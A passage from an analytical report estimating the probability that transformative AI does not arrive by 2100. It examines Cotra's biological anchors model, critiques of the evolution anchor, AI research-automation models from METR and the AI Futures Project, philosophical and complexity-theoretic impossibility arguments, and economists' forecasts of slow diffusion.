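The model is almost no help in dividing the residual between "later" and "never". Algorithms and hardware both reach their limits by about 2070, and after that the affordable amount of compute grows only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, it takes 53 years to close a fivefold gap and 78 years for each further tenfold increase. A requirement of 10^40 FLOP would therefore be out of reach for several more centuries, and one in the reserve might be out of reach forever. But this slow growth follows from limits that Cotra picked as round numbers, and she considered her hardware forecast especially unreliable after 2040.

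Those limits affect the residual more than the speed of progress does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If that held for transformative AI, the 100,000-fold improvement allowed under the evolution hypothesis would take about 11 years instead of 33. Transformative AI would probably arrive earlier, but the requirement in 2100 would still be 10^36 FLOP. Raising the algorithmic limit a hundredfold would cut the evolution hypothesis's contribution to the residual from five points to about three, because it would then require about as much computation in 2100 as the long-horizon hypothesis. If chips stopped getting cheaper after a thousandfold improvement, the largest run in 2100 would be about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, some 50 times too small for the long-horizon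 median.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra, by her own account, spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and budgets. Even near-term estimates depend heavily on the choice of inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with conservative settings, 18% with best-guess settings and 45% with aggressive settings.

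Hadshar put the superforecasters' median forecasts of prices, budgets and algorithms from the 2022 forecasting tournament into the model and kept Cotra's six hypotheses and their weights. The probability by 2100 fell from 78% to about 60%, with a range of 31% to 71%, so the residual rose to about 40%. Most of the change came from spending. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, with a doubling time of 8.4 years. At that rate the largest run in 2100 would cost about $19 billion, roughly a hundredth of Cotra's figure. But Epoch AI's estimates showed by 2023 that a single run had already cost more than $35 million. The 40% is therefore a poor guide to the residual, though it shows how much the model depends on continued spending.

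### Testing the evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor is an upper limit on the computation needed, because if blind natural selection could produce intelligence with a certain amount, engineers should need no more. Cotra assumed that nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. The typical animal was tiny for most of that time, so she used a nematode worm, with perhaps 10^4 operations per second, as the average ancestor. She also assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment.

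10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The result isn't very sensitive to the choice of worms. Seven billion humans at 10^15 operations a second together perform about 7 × 10^24, close to the 10^25 she assigned to the worms.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main objections. Several critics argue that 10^41 FLOP is too low because it counts only nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating enough of the animals' bodies and surroundings, including weather, food and predators, for intelligence to be an advantage. Jennifer Lin, one of these critics, thinks the surroundings could take up a large fraction of the total compute, but gives no figure. Nuño Sempere, another, estimated that they would add between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is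 negligible next to 10^41 unless the true value is far above his range. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on his numbers and gave up.

Cotra had considered how much computation the simulated environment would need. In a passage that Sempere quotes in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, she observes that running a video game takes about as much computation as running the AI agent that plays it, and she sees no reason why environments should come to need relatively more. If so, simulating the environment would only double the total. However, the comparison suits large agents better than worms. No video game runs on 10^4 operations a second, and if a worm's environment took a million times as much computation as its nervous system, rerunning evolution would take 10^47 FLOP. Many worms could share the same environment, which would reduce the total, but nobody knows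 by how much.

The most extreme version of this objection assumes that every molecule must be simulated. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* assigns one calculation per second to each atom in all living things and their surroundings. The factors in its estimate multiply to about 10^60 FLOP, although the post gives 10^70. No conceivable budget would cover either figure. But its author sees little reason to think that AI developers will run into this bound, since they already have working brains to study.

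Another approach, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Ege Erdil, starts from the energy in the sunlight that the Earth received. Erdil converted it into computation at the theoretical minimum energy per operation, which gave 10^45 FLOP. No animal comes close to that efficiency. When Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human brain instead, they got 6 × 10^40, and with the whole human body 2 × 10^40, both slightly below Cotra's figure. This agreement supports Cotra's figure less than it appears to. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second on about 20 watts. At the brain's efficiency, all the sunlight intercepted over 10^16 seconds would power nearly 10^47 FLOP, so an answer near 10^40 must count only a tiny part of it. The method also doesn't settle the question of environments, because it estimates how much thinking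 the sunlight could have powered and leaves out the computation needed to simulate everything else.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a more general problem with learning from evolution: observers can only find themselves on planets where evolution produced intelligent life. Suppose that animals with nervous systems evolve on a million planets, but only one planet produces a species able to ask how it evolved. That species would look back on 10^41 FLOP of evolution and conclude that 10^41 is enough, when the expected compute for one success was a million times higher. Ahuja and Schmidt list an adjustment for this effect of up to six orders of magnitude, which raises the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP. Crows and octopuses evolved considerable intelligence on separate branches of the tree of life, and humans would be here whether or not they had. This suggests that evolution doesn't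 need extraordinary luck to produce crow-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how much luck the step from there to human intelligence took.

However, engineers have advantages over natural selection. Cotra points out that animal populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Engineers can build cleaner tests and reward the exact behaviour they want. Their results so far also suggest that they can search more efficiently. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 operations a second, evolution would use as much computation as the whole of AlphaStar's training in a hundredth of a second, far too little time to produce an animal that could play StarCraft. For reasons like these, Marius Hobbhahn would lower the weight on the evolution anchor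 from 10% to 3%, according to Ahuja and Schmidt.

None of these arguments changes the residual much. If the critics are right and evolution is unaffordable, its contribution rises from five points to ten and the residual from 22% to 27%. Giving evolution Hobbhahn's 3% and spreading the other seven points over the hypotheses that require less compute lowers the residual to about 19%. The objections would matter more if they persuaded a forecaster to enlarge the reserve. Cotra justified a reserve of only 10% partly on the grounds that 10^41 FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and that few experts could be sure such a large training run would fail. Someone who thinks evolution used 10^47 FLOP has less reason to be confident that 10^41 would be enough.

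### The model as a bound

Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out but still found the model useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats it as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. The model describes an unusually crude method of steadily improving the algorithms of 2020 and training one gigantic network. If that method would work by a certain date, some cleverer method might work earlier. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought the whole approach worthless. Karnofsky argues that much of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions the report does not make about how transformative AI will be developed.

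If the crude method has a 78% chance of being affordable by 2100 and other methods can only add to that, the residual is at most 22%. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought the model's probabilities for later dates were too low for this reason. But the bound holds only if computation is the last thing missing. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she mentioned that developers might have enough computation and know how to use it but still lack the data or training environments. The bound also depends on someone wanting to build the system and being free to do so.

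In August 2022 she revised parts of the model and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. One change was to the price of computation, and Hadshar lists her new figure for 2025 as 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, about ten times what her original trend implied. She had based the old price on an outdated chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get and assumed that developers would use their chips less fully than they did. If a dollar buys ten times as much computation in every year, the largest affordable run in 2100 is about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, which is twice the evolution median instead of a fifth of it. Evolution's chance then rises from slightly under one half to slightly over, so the 22% hardly changes even though the median date moved by a decade.

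More surprising evidence has come from the systems themselves. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, but the largest by late 2026 have probably used around 10^27 FLOP or less, which at Cotra's rate is under two minutes of evolution. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding about four times faster, which is probably too high. An AI Futures Project author who weighed several sources settled on a factor of two, and a METR study measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. Even a factor of two is impressive for systems that began by learning to predict the next piece of text, the task with the shortest horizon in Cotra's scheme.

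If algorithms became twice as efficient every eight months after 2020, 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is above the lifetime median and within a factor of 20 of the short-horizon median, but nobody has transformative AI yet. Cotra's rule of discarding amounts of compute that companies have already tried would therefore shift some probability from the hypotheses that require the least compute to those that require more. If the rule removed eight percentage points in total, the residual would rise from 22% to 22 / 0.92, or about 24%.

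The capabilities of these systems have a larger effect in the other direction. Someone who believed in the long-horizon or evolution hypothesis, or in the reserve, should have been surprised to see so much useful work from so little computation. Suppose that the performance of AI in 2026 was three times as likely if one of the four cheapest hypotheses is right. Those four had 65% of the weight and now have

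(3 × 65) / (3 × 65 + 35) ≈ 85%

With the shortfalls from the table above, the residual falls to about 12%. The factor of three is only an illustration. One reason not to use a much larger factor is that language models learn from text that humans wrote, so they inherit some of what evolution and culture discovered without repeating the process. They may still lack an ability that no text conveys, even if they do very well on skills that people have written down.

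Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with foreseeing the current AI boom but finds a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible. It says the current debate is over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates are mostly held by people who expect the present approach to fail. In Cotra's model, part of the residual came from the possibility that transformative AI would be too expensive. The residual now depends much more on whether current methods lack something that more spending cannot provide.

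### Models of AI research automating itself

Most newer forecasts don't use the brain as a yardstick. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks AI can complete, and extends the trend to an "Automated Coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI with that skill could improve AI further. The model includes possible slowdowns in the growth of chips, money and labor, and the speedup from AI helping to develop AI.

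In 2026 the group added two other ways of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. The second has a simple version with three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

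This calculation has no residual. Any positive growth rate leads to a date, and even a doubling time of ten years would give 2069. The trend could break, but the probability of that has to be estimated separately because the formula doesn't include it.

The full model has a less obvious version of the same problem. It models the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at 105%, so the share reaches 100% at a definite level of capability, and coding is then fully automated. The group argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave humans better at some important coding tasks forever, which it finds unrealistic.

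METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a ceiling of 100%, so automation gets ever closer to completion and never arrives there. Thomas Kwa built this model with 8 parameters, where the AI Futures Model has 33, and made several of its assumptions deliberately conservative. The share of AI research that machines can do is

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

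where σ is the standard logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). C is the amount of computing power, S is the efficiency of the software, and their product is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows from better AI. Software efficiency grows at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human research labor, α and ζ are the returns to labor and computing power, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. People work only on the tasks that machines can't do, so when AI handles 99% of them, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people. Kwa supposed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026. His median date for 99% is in 2032.

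The two ceilings can be compared directly if both curves have the same slope. Let x stand for the expression inside the brackets after σ. At x = 3, a curve that levels off at 105% reaches 100%, and coding is fully automated. A curve that levels off at 100% is at 95% at that point and needs x = 4.6 to reach 99%. Going from x = 3 to x = 4.6 takes 11 to 830 times as much effective compute across Kwa's range for v. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026 (2.6 times from more computing power and 5 times from better software). At that rate, the difference would be one to three years.

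While growth is that fast, the choice of ceiling hardly affects the date, but it can determine whether the milestone is ever reached. As long as effective compute keeps rising, the 105% curve is certain to reach full automation, while the 100% curve never does. Both are certain to reach 99%. Nobody has data from the last few percent of AI research that could show which ceiling is right. METR argues that 99% would be transformative anyway, since most of its simulations show AI research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. That is plausible, but the model covers only AI research, not the effects on the wider economy that would make AI transformative.

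The conditions that could delay the METR forecast are therefore more informative than its central date. Kwa found that delaying 99% automation past 2036 would take both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns, unless automation was slower than in nearly all of the range he considered. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". He describes the wall as a slowdown in computing power and labor around 2030, with no new designs and nothing new worth spending money on. His model does not estimate the probability of a wall or a deliberate slowdown, so the whole residual lies outside it.

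Forecasters who use these models often use their own judgment to add probability to late dates. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved the model's 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 in his own forecast, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and data might run short. That left about 10% for dates after 2085, so his residual for 2100 must be a little smaller. In the August 2026 forecasts, another author, Brendan Halstead, cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". This roughly doubled the probability of a later date or none. These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out political halts.

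Davidson's takeoff simulations link these models to Cotra's. He estimated the training requirement in a similar way, with a median of about 10^36 FLOP for AGI using 2022 algorithms, and added the effect of AI on research into software and chips. Better software gets more out of each physical operation. His Open Philanthropy report gives the example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Partly automated research therefore brings the requirement closer before AGI exists. When he drew the inputs at random from his own beliefs, 89% of the simulations reached full automation of the economy before 2100, with a median of 2043. (These simulations are separate from his other model, which puts an explicit weight on impossibility.) The residual of 11% is half of Cotra's, even though full automation is a demanding milestone. The simulations are now out of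 date as forecasts. The AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Cotra's model with its weights updated for 2026, Davidson's simulations and Lifland's adjusted forecast all leave around a 10% chance that the milestone they forecast is not reached by 2100. These estimates are not independent, because Davidson built on Cotra's work and the AI Futures Project built on Davidson's. Lifland was also forecasting only the automation of coding. Even so, 10% to 15% is a fair reading of the chance that the technology itself will not be ready by 2100. The forecasting panel's figure is higher, at 20%, but the panel was not told to assume that work would continue uninterrupted.

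## Weighing the arguments that AI cannot be built or will not transform the world

Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have given detailed reasons for doubting that AI will ever match people or change the world very much. Each reason supports a particular way that transformative AI could fail to arrive by 2100, sometimes not the one its author had in mind. Many of these reasons concern human-level machines, so a forecaster has to check whether they also count against transformative AI.

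### Gödel, skill and complex systems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no computer can equal a human mind, because a computer is such a set of rules in physical form, whereas a human mathematician can see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

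But G is true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician faced with a huge set of rules usually can't tell whether they are. She can prove that if the rules are consistent then G is true, but a computer following those same rules can prove that too. Even great logicians have trusted inconsistent rules. In 1902, Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his foundations of arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction.

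Even if the argument were sound, it would barely change the residual probability. It would show that for every computer there is some statement of arithmetic that a person can prove and the computer can't, but designing a drug or running a factory doesn't require proving such statements. Ordinary mathematics also seems to be within AI's reach. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

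The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that experts respond to a whole situation at once, whereas most AI programs of the time relied on stored facts and explicit rules. In his view, no list of rules could replace a good nurse's judgment, because someone would need further rules to decide when each rule applies, and more rules for those. He thought people acquire this kind of skill through having a body, needs and a life among other people.

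Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which kept failing outside narrow settings. Neural networks avoid much of his criticism because they learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. He came to see them as more promising, though he doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise as people do. But a machine can get the same result as a person in a different way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, a very different method from Kasparov's.

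His argument is strongest for physical skills that nobody has recorded, such as calming a frightened patient or repairing the pipes in an old house. But engineers could give an AI a robotic body and years of practice, so the argument is better evidence that automating these skills would be extremely difficult than that it would be impossible. It also matters more for full automation of labor than for transformative AI, which might come from automated research alone.

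*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, makes a more general case that human-level AI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings. The behavior of such systems never settles into a stable statistical pattern, so no mathematical model can predict it well. Because computers can only run mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

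Nobody can predict such systems in detail, but the conclusion follows only if building an intelligent machine requires a predictive model of an intelligent human, and evolution produced intelligence without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines can't get around the problem by learning from past data, because human language has no stable pattern to learn. Their book appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people now hold open-ended conversations with language models. The models still make odd mistakes, but this use is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines will not master language. People also find unprecedented situations difficult, and a transformative system would only need to handle them about as well as people do.

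If Landgrebe and Smith were right, transformative AI would probably never arrive, so their argument at least addresses the right milestone. But it rules out too much of what machines already do.

### The proof that learning is intractable

A more precise argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they claim that nobody can create it in practice, because finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Their theorem would therefore support the view that human-level AI is extremely difficult to build, rather than impossible.

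They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by learning from examples. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour a person might show in it. Both are written as strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of each situation's string. Ingenia has to find a program that behaves like a human and is no longer than some fixed limit.

The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. A random guess is human-like with probability |B_s| / |B|. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

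Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia may also fail to find such a program most of the time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than that. Her data contain no errors, she can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program certainly exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

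Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thought. The solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some efficient program below a certain length predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

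Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could give it the labelled strings from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh strings and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise there almost certainly is none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

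"Intractable" here means that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of n. For example, if the time doubled with every extra digit, 100 extra digits would multiply it by about 10^30. Results of this type assume that a large family of hard problems has no efficient solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step that replaces human behaviour with labelled strings. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the learning method works on any data that a computer can efficiently generate, but Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. It could do that and still fail on the puzzle without contradiction. The theorem therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists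 have known since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess mostly follow the rules, and the scenes people respond to also have regular structure. To show what happens when a proof leaves out this structure, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Every step of the proof still holds, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same reasoning implies that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is also intractable.

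Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. One way is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that such data is hard to learn from, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to use the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including secret codes whose output no machine could learn to predict from examples. But people do long calculations on paper, and if the data include their notes, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out the notes or the secret key, learning can become impossible for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. A method with the right biases might learn human behaviour even if a blind search never could, though he doesn't claim to show that such a method exists.

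Language models already meet Ingenia's low standard for texts of ordinary length. If the situation is a page of text and the behaviour is the next word a person might write, the models choose a plausible word far more often than a random draw from the dictionary would. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that as situations become more complex, any feasible system will be wrong in exponentially many of them. Success at any particular length cannot refute a claim about ever-longer situations. But the theorem also does not specify a length at which the errors should begin, so it could be true and have no practical effect this century.

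Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to behaviour that resembles a human's. A system that designed better batteries by methods no chemist would use could fail Ingenia's test and still transform the economy. Much of the paper is a warning to psychologists against treating AI systems as models of the mind. That warning may be right, but it doesn't affect the probability that transformative AI never arrives or arrives after 2100.

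### Consciousness and understanding

Other critics argue that machines can never understand anything or have experiences. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. But Searle assumed that the answers were good, so his argument gives no reason to expect machines to answer badly.

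The definitions of AGI and transformative AI don't mention consciousness, and a vaccine designed by an unconscious machine would protect people as well as any other. Consciousness affects the probability that transformative AI never arrives or arrives after 2100 only if, as Penrose claims, it enables people to do things that no machine can. Critics can test that claim against what machines do. Some customers may insist on a conscious priest or therapist, but this would preserve particular jobs without preventing the rest of the economy from changing.

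### Missing ideas and many requirements

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, text contains too little information about the physical world, and a system that produces one word after another can't plan by imagining the consequences of its actions. He left Meta to start a company that trains AI to predict what will happen in its surroundings. LeCun expects machines to match people eventually, so his argument is about how and when that will happen.

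People often treat his argument as a reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive at all. Suppose that a forecaster thinks LeCun has a 50% chance of being right. If he is, researchers still have 74 years after 2026 to find another approach. The same interval before 2026 goes back to 1952, four years before the field adopted the name "artificial intelligence". If she thinks there is a 10% chance that every other approach also fails before 2100, his argument contributes

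0.5 × 0.10 = 5%

to the residual. To get 20% from it, she would need a 40% chance that every other approach fails, and LeCun's criticism of language models gives no support for that.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April, the longest software tasks that AI models could complete with 80% reliability took human experts 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of about three hours for Mythos. The median expert gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes only about 1.4 doublings, so the experts were expecting progress to slow a great deal. But AI systems can easily check their own work in software, and LeCun's doubts are mainly about the physical world.

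A second argument for extreme difficulty is that if transformative AI requires many things to go right, it can be unlikely even when each of them is likely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this reasoning to AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten requirements and estimated the probability of each, assuming the world had already met the earlier ones.

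| Requirement by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for such AI | 60% |
| A way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Massive expansion of chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
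| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five requirements concern difficulty, and their probabilities multiply to 1.1%. The other five mostly belong to the catastrophe and halt branches, and their probabilities multiply to 38%. The low total is therefore mostly due to difficulty.

In a discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that people can multiply probabilities only if the events are independent, while cheap AI and large-scale chip production obviously go together. The objection is not quite right, because for any two events

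P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the exact probability that both happen, even if the events are closely related, as long as the second probability takes the first event into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities did take earlier events into account. They would have given the expansion of chip production much less than 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier requirements were met.

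Such conditional probabilities are difficult to estimate, however. When estimating the chance that war does not derail AI, a forecaster must assume that the world has already built enormous numbers of chip factories and power stations. In that world, a war over Taiwan big enough to prevent their construction has probably not happened, so 70% looks too low. But even if none of the five derailments could happen, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

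A more serious problem is that progress on one requirement can make up for a shortfall on another. Better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, and an AI that excels at research might transform the economy even with clumsy robots. Suppose that success depends on five independent factors, each equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected by similar amounts. If they only have to be good enough in total, the chance of success may be one half, but a forecaster who requires each factor to beat expectations would put it at 1 in 32.

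For 2100, the same framework gives 41%, which leaves a residual of 59%. Raising the average probability of the requirements (strictly, the geometric mean) from 58% to 91% is enough to lift the total from 0.4% to 41%. With an average of 98%, the total would be 82%. Few people can tell whether they believe a requirement has a 91% or a 98% chance of being met over 74 years, but in this framework that difference changes the residual from 59% to 18%.

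Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use a stricter milestone than transformative AI. It excludes both superhuman AI that is expensive to run and cheap AI that is much better at some tasks than others. Either might still transform the world, so their 59% is too high for this report's question even if every estimate behind it is right.

### Capable machines in a slow economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, each with its own delays. Many factory owners first used electric motors only to replace the central steam engine, and gained little. Large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.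 Businesses will have to reorganise in similar ways to benefit from AI, and hospitals and airlines will have to prove that it is safe before relying on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology and expect AI to have large effects over several decades, so their argument supports a later date for transformative AI more than it supports "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecasts show how much difference the delay could make. If the world needs d years after AGI to change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, AGI has to arrive by 2100 − d for that change to happen by 2100. The results below come from the overall curve of the panel's answers, with a straight line between 2065 and 2100.

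| Delay after AGI | AGI must arrive by | Residual for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 20% |
| 10 years | 2090 | 26% |
| 20 years | 2080 | 31% |
| 35 years | 2065 | 40% |
| 50 years | 2050 | 60% |

A delay of 10 to 20 years seems more reasonable than one of 35 to 50 years. The shorter delay adds 6 to 11 percentage points to the residual. The longer one resembles the history of electricity, counted from the first power stations. But companies are already reorganising around AI, years or decades before the panel expects AGI, so much of the adjustment may be over by the time AGI arrives. AGI could also help companies adopt it, for example by rewriting old software or training staff.

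Economists expect slow diffusion even if AI becomes extremely capable very soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and is as cheap and reliable as human workers. Robots can help in any home or factory, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

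The respondents then forecast American economic growth for 2045 to 2049 if the scenario came true. The median economist predicted 3.5% a year, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. Without assuming the scenario, economists predicted 2.5%. Their most common reason for expecting such a modest effect was that new technologies take decades to spread. The respondents also forecast how much generative AI would be used at work in 2050, twenty years after it overtakes people at most tasks in the rapid scenario. The median economist expected it to assist with 62% of working hours, and the median superforecaster expected 33%.

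Growth of 4% may still be compatible with transformative AI. By 2100 it would make the economy about three times as large as 2.5% growth would. British output grew by only about 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way. But that was a sharp break with the near-stagnation of earlier centuries, whereas 4% is about the average American rate from 1951 to 1973. Most of these respondents therefore seem to expect a strong but fairly familiar economy.

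There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on their answers. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have biased the forecasts towards those rates, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. The forecasts also stop at 2050, and a technology that spreads slowly could have most of its effect between then and 2100. Even for the late 2040s, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7% under the rapid scenario, and the median AI expert gave the same chance of growth above 9.3%.

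Better information about AI's capabilities may not settle whether AI will transform the economy. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 19.4% of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2050, while disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Respondents may have pictured the scenarios somewhat differently, which would exaggerate the gap between the two figures, but probably not by enough to change which is larger. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AGI is near can therefore greatly lower her probability that it is extremely hard to build while hardly changing her probability that it fails to transform the economy.

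Economic forecasts vary even more than the survey responses. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in a University of Pennsylvania model, AI has raised GDP by only 3.7% in 2075. These low estimates are for AI roughly like today's, which assists with a limited range of tasks, so they are weak evidence about machines that could replace a whole research department.

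The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to matter more. In spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity (level 8), 24% that it would rank with agriculture (level 9) and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans (level 10). Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Levels 9 and 10 are the closest match for transformative AI, because its definition refers to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Experts gave those two levels a combined chance of roughly 35% by 2040, although the panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of strict AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many panelists think AI could transform the world without first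 meeting the strict definition of AGI.

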